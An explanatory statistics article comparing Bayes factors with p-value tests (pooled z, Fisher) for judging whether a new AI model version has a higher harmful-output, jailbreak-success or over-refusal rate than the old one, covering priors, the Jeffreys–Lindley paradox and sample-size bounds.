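# Bayes factors and significance tests for comparing the harmful-output rates of two AI models

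## What is being compared, and what "fewer samples" can mean

Significance tests and Bayes factors are two statistical methods for judging whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Evaluators of AI systems can use either one to compare two versions of a language model. A developer releasing a new version wants to know whether it produces harmful output or refuses requests more often than the old one, and whether it yields more easily to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Writing, running and judging each test prompt takes time and money, so a method that reached equally reliable conclusions from fewer prompts would be worth adopting. Whether the Bayes factor does this depends a good deal on what "fewer" means.

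### The data: two counts of failures

The evaluator sends n prompts to the old model and n prompts to the new one. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) then labels each response yes or no. *The Safety Operator* (2026), for example, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A judge model gave several verdicts on each response, and the majority verdict became the label. For harmful prompts, "yes" meant the attack had succeeded, and for harmless prompts, it meant the model had wrongly refused. *SafeStart* (2026) used an existing safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, and counted a response as unsafe if the classifier's output began with "unsafe".

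After the judging, the data consist only of a table with two rows (old model, new model) and two columns (failures, non-failures). The notation 0/100 against 5/100 means that the old model failed on none of 100 prompts and the new model failed on 5 of 100.

The usual statistical treatment regards each label as the toss of a biased coin. The bias of the coin is the harmful-output rate, the probability that the judge labels a model's response to a prompt from the stated test set harmful. If that rate is θ and the tosses are independent, the number of failures x follows a binomial distribution:

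P(x failures in n prompts) = C(n, x) · θ^x · (1 − θ)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x prompts out of n. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, treat language-model evaluations in this way, and they also point out where the coin-toss picture fails, as when several questions concern the same passage of text. Running both models on the same prompts, or relying on a judge that makes mistakes, complicates it further.

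The choice of method matters because test sets are often small and failures are rare. Bowyer and colleagues put specialised test sets at tens to hundreds of examples per task, because expert labels are expensive, and cite a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost about $2 million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful queries. Only a small portion of the queries produced harmful output when each was sent once, but the number that did so at least once rose steadily for every model as the queries were repeated up to 10,000 times. An evaluator who takes one response per prompt should therefore expect harmful-output counts at or near zero.

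### P-values, false positives and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models have equal rates. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the evaluator declares a difference when the p-value is below 0.05.

A procedure's false-positive rate is how often, in the long run, it declares a difference when the true rates are equal. Its power is how often it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Planners usually fix both and solve for n. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which tested whether an added safety layer made models escalate risky conversations properly, aimed for 80% power at a two-sided 5% level. The study needed at least 197 conversations per model, with both conditions run on the same conversations,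 to detect a small-to-moderate effect, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% or between 5% and 10%.

The standard tests for two separate samples are the pooled z-test and Fisher's exact test. The pooled z-test divides the observed difference in rates by the standard error it would have if both models shared one rate, estimated from the combined data. If one model produces 0 harmful outputs in 100 and the other produces 5 in 100, the shared rate is 2.5%, the standard error is 0.022, and the difference of 0.05 is 2.26 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, this corresponds to a p-value of 0.024.

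Fisher's test doesn't use the normal curve. It holds the total at five failures and calculates the probability of each split between the models if every response were equally likely to be one of the five. The probability that all five come from the new model is then 0.030. Adding the probability that all five come from the old model gives a p-value of 0.059.

So the same data are significant at the 5% level under one standard test but not under the other. The normal approximation is unreliable when counts are this small, while Fisher's test is conservative. Its p-value can take only certain values, so its true false-positive rate is often well below 5%. Any claim that the Bayes factor needs fewer samples than a significance test has to specify which test.

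### The Bayes factor

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Write H0 for "the rates are equal" and H1 for "the rates differ". Then

BF10 = P(data | H1) / P(data | H0)

and BF01 is its reciprocal. Neither hypothesis names particular rates, so each of these probabilities is an average: one computes the probability of the data for every possible value of the rates and weights the results by a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value was beforehand. Hoffmann, Hofman and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Bayesian Tests of Two Proportions*, accordingly describe the Bayes factor as a ratio of average likelihoods.

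A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, makes the arithmetic easy. Under H1, each model has its own uniform prior, so every count from 0 to 100 is equally probable for each model. The pair (0, 5) therefore has probability 1/101 × 1/101, or 1 in 10,201. Under H0, the models share one rate with a uniform prior, so every total from 0 to 200 is equally probable. Given a total of five, the probability that all five come from the new model is 0.030, as in Fisher's test. The pair therefore has probability 1/201 × 0.030, or about 1 in 6,770. Dividing the probability under H1 by the probability under H0 gives BF10 = 0.66, or BF01 = 1.5.

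By this measure, 0/100 against 5/100 is very slight evidence that the models do *not* differ, even though the p-value is 0.024. The disagreement comes from averaging over the prior under H1, which puts most of its weight on pairs of rates such as 40% and 70%. These pairs make the observed counts almost impossible, so they lower the average. A prior concentrated on low rates and modest differences would give a different result.

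To get from a Bayes factor to a belief one needs a starting point. Bayes' rule in the form that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published in 1921 supplies the link:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose two evaluators see 0/100 harmful outputs from one model and 5/100 from the other. An evaluator who began with even odds would end with a 60% probability that the models' rates don't differ. One who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a difference would end with odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of it. The data shift both evaluators' odds by the same factor.

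The verbal labels for the strength of that evidence are conventions. In *A Puzzle of Proportions*, Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) give the usual bands, in which a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. They also advise reading the Bayes factor as a continuous measure. Jeffreys's scale went up in half-powers of ten, so that evidence against H0 became "substantial" at about 3.2, "strong" at 10 and "decisive" at 100. The 5% level for p-values is a convention too. A task force of the American Statistical Association (ASA) advised researchers who need a threshold for a decision to set it according to the goals of the study and the consequences of error.

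### Two things named after Jeffreys

Harold Jeffreys (1891–1989), a British geophysicist and statistician, gave his name to both a prior and a test. They are easy to confuse because his test did not use the prior that bears his name.

The Jeffreys prior is meant for estimation. Jeffreys wanted a rule for choosing a prior that would represent the same beliefs however the unknown quantity was expressed, for example as a rate or as odds. His rule sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown. For a yes/no outcome with rate θ, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). As *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts, the rule yields the arc-sine law, which is the Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

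Jeffreys's Bayes factor test assesses whether a difference exists at all. A smooth prior over two rates gives exact equality a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it, so Jeffreys gave equality its own positive prior probability. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the history of this idea and describe the version for two proportions that Jeffreys published in 1935. It gives half the prior probability to equal rates, with a uniform prior on the shared rate, and half to unequal rates, with an independent uniform prior on each. The calculation above for 0/100 against 5/100 uses this test.

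Replacing the uniform priors in the 1935 test with Beta(1/2,1/2) raises the Bayes factor for comparing 0/100 with 5/100 from 0.66, which favors equal rates, to about 2.7, which favors different rates. Dablander and colleagues advise against this substitution. The Beta(1/2,1/2) density is infinite at 0 and 1, and if a true rate is exactly 0 or 1, the test can fail to settle on the right hypothesis no matter how much data is collected.

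Bernardo (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, calls the estimation rule the objective prior of choice for ordinary problems with one unknown, but rejects the lump of probability on the null. He objects that, for any fixed lump, the test will wrongly favour equality for some small true differences, and that the size of these differences shrinks as the sample grows. Etz and Wagenmakers present this behaviour as one Jeffreys intended, in which a difference must span more standard errors to count as evidence when the sample is larger.

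### The probability that the new model is worse

Many Bayesian tools also report the posterior probability that one option has the higher rate. This probability is neither a Bayes factor nor a substitute for one, though it seems like the natural quantity for an evaluator to want.

Hoffmann and colleagues show the gap with a made-up experiment in which 50 of 100 untrained bees and 65 of 100 trained bees approached a blue disc. With independent uniform priors on the two rates, the probability that the trained bees had the higher rate was 0.984. With a prior that ties the two rates together, the Bayes factor for "higher" over "equal" was only 4.7, which gives "higher" a probability of 0.826 if the two hypotheses start at even odds. The first calculation rules out equality from the start, so all the probability goes to "higher" or "lower". Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers (2021), in *Informed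 Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test*, object that two widely available software packages also rule out equality. Their own method divides the probability among "better", "worse" and "no difference". In an invented trial with 249 successes out of 500 against 269 out of 500, it raised the probability of no difference from 0.50 to 0.76.

The gap is wider for rare failures. The table below keeps the old model at 0/100 failures and increases the new model's failures. The last two columns use uniform priors.

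| New model's failures in 100 | p, pooled z-test | p, Fisher's test | Probability new model is worse (equality ruled out) | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.121 | 0.970 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.986 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.993 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.997 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.998 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.999 | 12 |

At five failures, the probability that the new model is worse is almost 99%, but the Bayes factor slightly favours no difference. Restricting H1 to "the new model is worse" raises the Bayes factor only to 1.3.

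Two versions of a language model arguably never have *exactly* the same rate, so ruling out equality may do no harm. Gronau and colleagues suggest testing only the direction of the difference when the null hypothesis is implausible or uninteresting. But an evaluator who does this is no longer testing whether anything changed, and may find a high probability of "worse" even when the difference is too small to matter.

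### Evidence for no difference

Developers often want to show that an update left safety unchanged, but an ordinary p-value is of little use for this. Suppose each model fails on 1 of 20 prompts, or each fails on 5 of 100. The p-value is 1 in both cases, although the larger test provides far more information about whether the rates match. With uniform priors, BF01, the Bayes factor in favor of equal rates, is 5.5 in the smaller test and 12.8 in the larger. Dablander and colleagues call this the distinction between absence of evidence and evidence of absence. The exact values depend heavily on the prior, and an evaluator may find 5.5 too high for a total of forty responses.

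Significance testing can also support the claim that the difference between two models is small enough to ignore, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. The researcher chooses a margin in advance and uses an equivalence test to check whether the difference lies inside it. *SafeStart* used a margin of 3 percentage points. This may be closer to what a developer needs than support for a difference of exactly zero.

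### Three meanings of "fewer samples"

The loosest meaning of "fewer samples" is that the Bayes factor reaches its usual threshold sooner than the p-value reaches 0.05. In the table, the Bayes factor gets there later. When the old model has no failures, the z-test's p-value falls below 0.05 at four failures by the new model and Fisher's at six, while the Bayes factor passes 3 only at eight and 10 only at nine. A different prior could reverse this order. Either way, the comparison shows little about efficiency, because the thresholds carry different risks of error and any method will finish sooner with a less strict threshold.

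A stricter meaning of "fewer samples" is that one method needs fewer prompts to reach, say, 80% power after the thresholds are adjusted to give both methods the same false-positive rate. The customary bands for interpreting Bayes factors then no longer determine the threshold. For instance, with a threshold of 1 instead of 3, the Bayes factor would pick out the same rows of the table as Fisher's test at the 5% level. A saving that remained after the adjustment would be a real gain in efficiency.

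The last meaning of "fewer samples" is stopping early. An evaluator who checks results as they arrive can stop once they are conclusive. This may take fewer prompts on average than a plan with a fixed n, although an unclear comparison can run longer. Hoffmann and colleagues count this among the main attractions of Bayesian testing, since repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and stopping once it falls below 0.05 inflates the false-positive rate. But some significance tests are designed for repeated checks. Gronau and colleagues mention one used by the commercial testing platform Optimizely, and Hoffmann and colleagues point to the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The right comparison for a Bayes factor with early stopping is therefore a sequential significance test, because comparing it with a fixed-n test would credit the Bayes factor with a reduction in prompts that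 comes from stopping early.

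## Mathematics: how the Bayes factor and the p-value are related

The Bayes factor for two failure counts has an exact formula. When the old model has no failures, Fisher's p-value is a factor in that formula, so an evaluator can calculate how small the p-value must be for the Bayes factor to reach 3 or 10. The required p-value changes with the number of prompts, which causes much of the disagreement between the two methods.

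### The closed-form Bayes factor

The test that Jeffreys published in 1935 is one of the independent-beta tests, which give each model's rate its own separate beta prior. A Beta(a,a) prior has the density

θ^(a − 1) · (1 − θ)^(a − 1) / B(a, a)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the total probability equal one. Setting a = 1 gives the uniform prior and a = 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior.

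Suppose the old model fails on y1 of n prompts and the new model on y2 of n. Under H1, the probability of one model's count y is the binomial probability averaged over the prior. The powers of θ in the binomial formula combine with those in the prior, and the integral is another beta function:

P(y | H1) = C(n, y) · B(a + y, a + n − y) / B(a, a)

Because the two priors are independent, the probability of both counts is the product of two such terms. Under H0 the models share one rate, so a single average covers all 2n responses:

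P(y1, y2 | H0) = C(n, y1) · C(n, y2) · B(a + y1 + y2, a + 2n − y1 − y2) / B(a, a)

Dividing the H0 probability by the H1 probability cancels the binomial coefficients and leaves

BF01 = B(a + y1 + y2, a + 2n − y1 − y2) · B(a, a) / [B(a + y1, a + n − y1) · B(a + y2, a + n − y2)]

Dablander and colleagues trace this formula to Jeffreys and to 1970s work on contingency tables, in which Gunel and Dickey suggested a = 1 as the default. A spreadsheet with a log-gamma function can evaluate the formula.

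With a = 1 the formula simplifies, because B(1 + y, 1 + n − y) equals 1/[(n + 1) · C(n, y)]:

BF01 = [(n + 1)² / (2n + 1)] × [C(n, y1) · C(n, y2) / C(2n, y1 + y2)]

The first bracket depends only on the number of prompts. The second is the probability that the failures would be split between the models as observed, given the total number of failures and assuming equal rates. Fisher's test adds to this the probabilities of all other splits at least as extreme, while the Bayes factor uses only the probability of the observed split.

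If both models answer 100 prompts each without a failure, the zero failures can be split between them in only one way, so the second bracket equals 1. The Bayes factor is then 101²/201 = 50.75 in favour of equal rates, as Dablander and colleagues report.

### No failures against k failures

Safety evaluators often face an old model with a clean record and a new one with a few failures. Setting y1 = 0 and y2 = k gives

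BF01 = [(n + 1)² / (2n + 1)] × C(n, k) / C(2n, k)

No split could point more strongly towards a worse new model than one in which it has all k failures. Fisher's one-sided p-value therefore has a single term, C(n, k)/C(2n, k), and the Bayes factor is that p-value times a multiplier. For 0/100 against 5/100, the p-value is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.0297

and multiplying by 50.75 gives the same BF01 of 1.5 as before. For large n the multiplier is close to n/2. With uniform priors, then, the Bayes factor in favour of equal rates is roughly Fisher's one-sided p-value times half the number of prompts sent to each model.

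The Jeffreys prior leads to a similar expression with a much smaller multiplier:

BF01 = M × [(n − 1/2)/(2n − 1/2)] × [(n − 3/2)/(2n − 3/2)] × … (k fractions), with M ≈ √(πn/2)

The product of fractions is almost the same as Fisher's p-value (0.0293 compared with 0.0297 for five failures in 100). But M is only 12.6 at n = 100, and multiplying the product by M gives a BF01 of 0.37, or a BF10 of 2.7. The Bayes factors under the two priors therefore differ by a factor of about √(n/2π), which is 4 at 100 prompts per model and nearly 13 at 1,000.

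The gap comes from how much probability each prior gives to low rates. The uniform prior gives 5% probability to rates below 5%, and the Jeffreys prior gives them 14%. To explain the data, one shared rate has to be low under H0, but two rates have to be low under H1. A prior that makes low rates improbable therefore reduces the probability of the data once under H0 and twice under H1.

The table shows how many times the new model must fail in 100 prompts to meet each common criterion for a difference, when the old model has no failures.

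| Criterion | Failures needed | Value at that count | Fisher's two-sided p at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test, p < 0.05 | 4 | p = 0.043 | 0.121 |
| Fisher's two-sided test, p < 0.05 | 6 | p = 0.029 | 0.029 |
| BF10 above 3, Jeffreys prior | 6 | 5.6 | 0.029 |
| BF10 above 10, Jeffreys prior | 7 | 11.6 | 0.014 |
| BF10 above 3, uniform prior | 8 | 5.8 | 0.007 |
| BF10 above 10, uniform prior | 9 | 12.2 | 0.003 |

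The multipliers explain the order of the rows. With uniform priors, BF10 exceeds 10 when the one-sided p-value is below 1/(10 × 50.75), or about 0.002. With the Jeffreys prior, BF10 exceeds 3 when the one-sided p-value is below about 0.027, close to the 0.025 cutoff for a two-sided Fisher test at the 5% level. With 100 prompts per model and no failures by the old one, requiring BF10 above 3 under the Jeffreys prior is therefore in practice the same rule as the Fisher test.

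### Fisher's p-value as a Bayesian probability

The figure of 0.0297 can also be read as a Bayesian posterior probability. Altham (1969), in *Exact Bayesian Analysis of a 2 × 2 Contingency Table, and Fisher's "Exact" Significance Test*, derived a relationship between Fisher's p-value and the posterior probability that one rate is below the other. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, sets out the identity. When two models are compared, Fisher's one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the *old* model has the higher failure rate, if the evaluator starts from a Beta(1,0) prior for the old model and a Beta(0,1) prior for the new one.

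The density of Beta(1,0) is proportional to 1/(1 − θ) and is concentrated near a failure rate of 100%, while the density of Beta(0,1) is proportional to 1/θ and is concentrated near zero. Neither density has a finite integral, so neither prior is a true probability distribution until it is updated with data. Using them together amounts to assuming that the old model is bad and the new one good, which is the opposite of what the evaluator suspects.

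The case where the old model has no failures can be checked by hand. After n clean responses, the old model's rate has a Beta(1, n) distribution and exceeds any value x with probability (1 − x)^n. After k failures in n responses, the new model's rate has a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Averaging (1 − x)^n over that distribution gives the probability that the old model's rate is higher. This is B(k, 2n − k + 1)/B(k, n − k + 1), which equals C(n, k)/C(2n, k), the p-value found above. Uniform priors on both rates lower this probability for 0/100 against 5/100 from 3.0% to 1.4%.

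Fisher's test is therefore more conservative than a Bayesian analysis with neutral, independent priors. In Howard's example, which compares 3 successes in 18 trials with 7 in 12, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 2.42%. The posterior probability that the true difference is in the opposite direction to the observed one is 1.07% with uniform priors and 0.87% with Jeffreys priors. The ordinary chi-square test, which is equivalent to the pooled z-test, gives 0.89%, and Howard shows that its closeness to the Jeffreys result is not a coincidence.

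Howard argues that independent priors are usually unrealistic, because learning one rate should change what we expect the other to be. He proposes a standard prior that links the two rates, rather than concluding that Fisher's test is too conservative. With this prior, the Bayesian result is more conservative than Fisher's test for small samples and less conservative for larger ones.

Altham's result concerns only the direction of a difference, so it doesn't convert Fisher's p-value into a Bayes factor for equality. That conversion still requires the multiplier, which grows with the number of prompts.

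### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

Suppose the old model never fails, the new model fails six times, and only the number of prompts changes.

| Prompts per model | Observed gap in rates (percentage points) | Fisher's two-sided p | BF01, uniform prior | BF01, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.029 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.031 | 7.8 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.031 | 78 | 2.0 |

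If one model has no failures and the other has six, Fisher's p-value hardly changes with the number of prompts. With many prompts and equal rates, each failure is about as likely to come from one model as from the other, so the chance that all six come from the same model is close to 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031. The Bayes factor, however, depends strongly on the number of prompts. For 0/1000 against 6/1000, the difference is significant at the 5% level by Fisher's test, but under the uniform prior the data are 7.8 times more probable if the rates are equal. The Jeffreys prior gives BF10 = 1.6, which is hardly any evidence of a difference.

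Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley described it in 1957, though Jeffreys had already set out the facts in 1939. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) gives the general result that, for a fixed value of the test statistic and almost any prior, BF01 goes to infinity as the sample grows, while the p-value stays the same. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that the two methods don't contradict each other, since they calculate different quantities, but keeps the word "paradox" because the difference in scaling is deep.

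At a fixed p-value, a larger sample means a smaller observed gap, as the second column of the table shows. The usual defence of the Bayes factor starts from this fact. Under H1 with a uniform prior, gaps of tens of percentage points are expected, so a gap of 0.06 points fits equality much better than it fits H1. Jeffreys intended the Bayes factor to behave this way, but Bernardo rejects this behaviour.

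The defence works only if the prior is believable. Few evaluators would think a failure rate of 70% as plausible as one of 0.5% for a model whose predecessor had just passed 1,000 prompts. If both hypotheses instead use a uniform prior from 0 to 2%, BF01 for 0/1000 against 6/1000 falls to a fiftieth of its former value, and the data favour a difference by 6.4 to 1. BF01 is proportional to the prior's upper limit as long as that limit is well above the observed rates.

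A more radical remedy changes how the prior relates to the sample size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, so the Bayes factor no longer depends on n. Berkes and Fiser (2011), in *A frequentist two-sample test based on Bayesian model selection*, give two means priors that narrow as the sample grows. An evaluator who did the same would start with different beliefs about the models depending on how many prompts the budget allowed. This is hard to justify as a statement of belief, but it may be acceptable as a way to build a test.

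The Bayes factor can still find real differences despite the paradox. The table holds the number of failures fixed as the test grows, but a model with a true failure rate of 5% will usually fail more times in a larger test. If 0/100 against 5/100 becomes 0/200 against 10/200, the uniform-prior BF10 rises from 0.66 to 11.

### Approximating the Bayes factor from z

The z-statistic and the number of prompts are enough for a rough Bayes factor even when both models have failures. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, revive an approximation that Jeffreys worked out in the 1930s:

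BF01 ≈ √n_eff · exp(−z² / 2)

For two groups of n1 and n2 responses, the effective sample size, n_eff, is n1·n2/(n1 + n2). With n responses per model it is n/2, so 100 responses per model give an n_eff of 50.

The formula is a ratio of two heights, one under each hypothesis. If the rates are equal, the observed difference follows a normal curve centred on zero, whose height at the observed value is exp(−z²/2) divided by √(2π) times the standard error. More data shrink the standard error, so for a fixed z this height grows in proportion to √n_eff. Under H1, if the prior is wide compared with the standard error, the height is roughly the prior density at the observed difference, which doesn't change with the sample size. The ratio of the first height to the second therefore also grows like √n_eff when z is fixed.

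In full, the approximation has a further factor, A, which depends on the prior. It equals 1 for a unit-information prior, a bell curve that carries as much information as a single observation. For other priors

A = 1 / [√(2π) · σ · g]

where g is the prior density at the observed difference and σ = √(p(1 − p)) for a pooled failure rate p. Independent uniform priors on the two rates give the difference d a triangular density, 1 − |d|.

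| Counts, old model against new | √n_eff · exp(−z²/2) | A for uniform priors | Approximate BF01, uniform priors | Exact BF01, uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/100 against 50/100 | 7.1 | 0.80 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0/100 against 5/100 | 0.54 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0/1000 against 6/1000 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 7.8 |

When failure rates are near 50%, uniform priors behave much like a unit-information prior. As failures become rarer, σ shrinks and A rises, so uniform priors shift the Bayes factor further towards equal rates. For 0 failures in 100 against 5 in 100, the simple formula without A gives BF10 = 1.8, which is between the 0.66 from uniform priors and the 2.7 from Jeffreys priors.

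Aust and colleagues checked the approximation, with A included, against 704 published t-tests and 39 published comparisons of two proportions. For the t-tests, it was wrong by more than a factor of three only in very small samples, and Jeffreys thought an error of that size would seldom matter. For the proportions, it closely tracked the Bayes factors from both the independent-beta test and the logit test, which puts its prior on the log odds ratio. The p-value alone had no clear relationship to either Bayes factor.

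The approximation requires a roughly normal estimate, a prior that is smooth and fairly flat over the range of the standard error, and a p-value not adjusted for multiple comparisons. It cannot be computed when neither model has any failures, because the pooled standard error is then zero and z is undefined, but the closed form still can. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem with confidence intervals, which collapse to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

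For p-values up to 0.10, Aust and colleagues give an even simpler rule, BF01 ≈ 3p√n_eff. At 100 prompts per model, p = 0.05 gives a Bayes factor of about 1, so a result that just reaches significance leaves the odds where they were. The full formula, with a unit-information prior, gives the p-values that correspond to the usual Bayes factor bands:

| Prompts per model | p-value at which BF10 = 3 | p-value at which BF10 = 10 |
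|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0010 |

Aust and colleagues find that the usual verbal labels for p-values match those for Bayes factors only when n_eff is about 8, or 16 prompts per model. At larger n_eff, the same p-value is weaker evidence. In their example, p = 0.01 gives BF10 = 3.65 at an n_eff of 50 and BF01 = 3.63 at an n_eff of 10,000. *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (2025) extends the approximation to hypotheses about several quantities at once, which an evaluator would need to test whether three or more versions have the same rate.

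The formula also limits how much support equal rates can receive. When the observed rates are equal, z is 0 and BF01 cannot exceed √n_eff under a unit-information prior. Reaching 10 therefore takes more than 200 prompts per model. If neither model produces a harmful output in 100 prompts, BF01 is 50.75 under uniform priors and 12.6 under Jeffreys priors. Both values exceed the unit-information limit of 7.1 because these priors assign little probability to such low rates. A developer who cites a Bayes factor of 50 as evidence that an update left safety unchanged is relying heavily on the assumption that such low rates were improbable.

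### Skorski's sample-size bounds

The Bayes factor's usual thresholds correspond to smaller p-values than 0.05, but that alone doesn't say how many extra prompts they require. Skorski (2019), in *On Bayes Factors for Success Rate A/B Testing*, approaches the question by asking how strong the evidence against equal rates could possibly be. He gives each hypothesis whichever prior fits the observed data best. For H1 this prior puts all its weight on the two observed rates, and for H0 it puts all its weight on their average. The resulting Bayes factor is

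BF01 = exp(−2n · JS)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two observed rates are. For rates p and q,

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2, with H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

For 0/100 against 5/100, JS is 0.0176 and BF01 is 0.029, so the best-case BF10 is 34.

When the observed rates stay the same, the exponent and z² both grow in proportion to n, so the two methods need comparable sample sizes. With observed rates of 0% and 5%, reaching a best-case BF10 of 10 requires ln(10)/(2·JS), or about 65 prompts per model. Reaching a t-statistic of 1.96, the threshold for the 5% level, requires 73. Skorski also finds that his two rules are close when he plots them for a 10% relative increase in the rate.

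Skorski's proof guarantees much less than these numbers suggest. It shows that the best-case BF01 is at most exp(−t²/16) when both observed rates are at most one half. Here t is the statistic of Welch's test, which is similar to the z-test but doesn't pool the rates. The required sample sizes therefore agree up to a constant factor. But by the inequality alone, the example would require about 700 prompts, almost ten times as many as the t-test requires, and Skorski conjectures that a better constant exists. A preprint, *Bounds on Bayes Factors for Binomial A/B Testing*, gave the bound as exp(−t²/2) with no condition on the rates. That version cannot hold in general, because t grows without limit as one rate approaches 0 and the other approaches 1, while the divergence stays bounded.

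Evaluators cannot use the best-case prior because it requires knowing the results in advance. Skorski notes that more diffuse priors may need more samples. With uniform priors and observed rates of 0% and 5%, BF10 is 6.3 at 180 prompts per model and passes 10 only at 200 prompts, three times the best-case figure. Aust and colleagues quote a bound for a wide class of priors that excludes those tailored to the results. For a p-value below 1/e, BF10 is at most 1/(−e·p·ln p). This limit is 2.5 at p = 0.05, which falls short of moderate evidence, and 13.9 at p = 0.005.

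For a prior fixed in advance, the ratio of the prompts needed for a BF10 of 10 to those needed for significance at the 5% level rises slowly with sample size. Under the unit-information approximation, a BF10 of 10 requires z² to reach 8.5 at 100 prompts per model, 10.8 at 1,000 and 13.1 at 10,000, while significance always requires 3.84. Since z² grows in proportion to the number of prompts when the observed rates stay the same, the Bayes factor requires about 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 times as many prompts in these three cases. The ratio is largest when evaluators are looking for the smallest differences, because these take the most prompts to detect. A BF10 of 10 is also a stricter threshold than 5% significance, so part of the benefit of the extra prompts is a lower false-positive rate.

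### When the two tests are the same test

Shively and Walker (2013), in *On the Equivalence between Bayesian and Classical Hypothesis Testing*, remove that imbalance by setting the Bayes factor's threshold so that both methods have the same false-positive rate. They then compare the methods' power and find that it is identical for a large class of problems, so neither method needs fewer observations than the other.

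The argument is easiest to follow for a normal sample with known variance 1, testing a mean of zero against a positive mean. Let T be the sum of the n observations. For any positive mean θ, the data are exp(θT − nθ²/2) times as probable as under a mean of zero, and this ratio rises with T. The Bayes factor averages these ratios over the prior, so it also rises with T. So for any prior, the Bayes factor exceeds its threshold exactly when T exceeds some cutoff. The prior and the threshold affect only the value of that cutoff, which sets the false-positive rate. The classical test also rejects when T exceeds a cutoff, so when the two tests have the same false-positive rate, they have the same cutoff and reject on exactly the same data.

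Shively and Walker extend this to several other cases, with conditions:

- For one-sided tests of a single unknown quantity, the data must be continuous and the likelihood ratio must rise steadily with the test statistic. Any prior on the alternative will then do.
- For two-sided tests of a single unknown quantity, the prior must also balance the two directions. In the normal example, it must be symmetric around zero.
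- When other unknown quantities are present, such as the variance in a t-test, those quantities need standard diffuse priors.

They mention that the one-sided result carries over to discrete data if the test may randomise at the boundary, which few evaluators would accept.

Because of this equivalence, a fixed Bayes factor threshold, such as the customary 3 or 10, gives a different false-positive rate at each sample size. In the normal example, the threshold must fall in proportion to 1/√n to keep that rate constant. In Berkes and Fiser's simulations of their test for two means, rejecting equality whenever the Bayes factor exceeded 3 produced 22% false positives with three observations per group and 15% with 100. Holding the rate at 5% required a threshold of 19.8 with three observations per group and 7.7 with 100. Their threshold levels off instead of continuing to fall because the priors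 narrow as the sample grows.

Their test also shows how a Bayes factor can gain power when the theorems' conditions don't hold. At the same false-positive rate, its rate of missing real differences was up to 25 percentage points lower than the t-test's, because one of its alternative hypotheses allowed the groups to have different variances. When the t-test's assumptions held, the Bayesian test was at most 1% less powerful. A Bayes factor can't gain power this way with harmful-output counts, because the rate of a yes/no outcome determines its variance.

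Shively and Walker don't treat two binomial rates, and their equivalence does not carry over to the independent-beta test. It does hold along the narrow path where the old model has no failures. With n fixed, each additional failure by the new model lowers Fisher's p-value and raises BF10, so a threshold on one always matches a threshold on the other. Across all possible results, the two methods can rank the same data differently:

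| Counts, old model against new | p, pooled z-test | Fisher's two-sided p | BF10, uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 against 5/100 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.66 |
| 10/100 against 20/100 | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.87 |

The result 0/100 against 5/100 is the stronger evidence of a difference under both significance tests but the weaker under the uniform-prior Bayes factor. No adjustment of the thresholds can make the same set of results count as differences under the tests and the Bayes factor, so their power can differ even when their false-positive rates match.

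The theorems don't establish which method would detect more differences. Shively and Walker prove that the Bayes factor is uniformly less powerful than the classical test when the other unknown quantities have an ordinary, non-diffuse prior, as they do in the independent-beta test. But their proof requires conditions that they verify for normal data and not for counts. Fisher's test is also conservative, so another method could detect more differences within the same 5% limit. Comparing the methods' power requires a calculation over every possible pair of counts.

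## Published trials reanalysed: how much the answer depends on the prior

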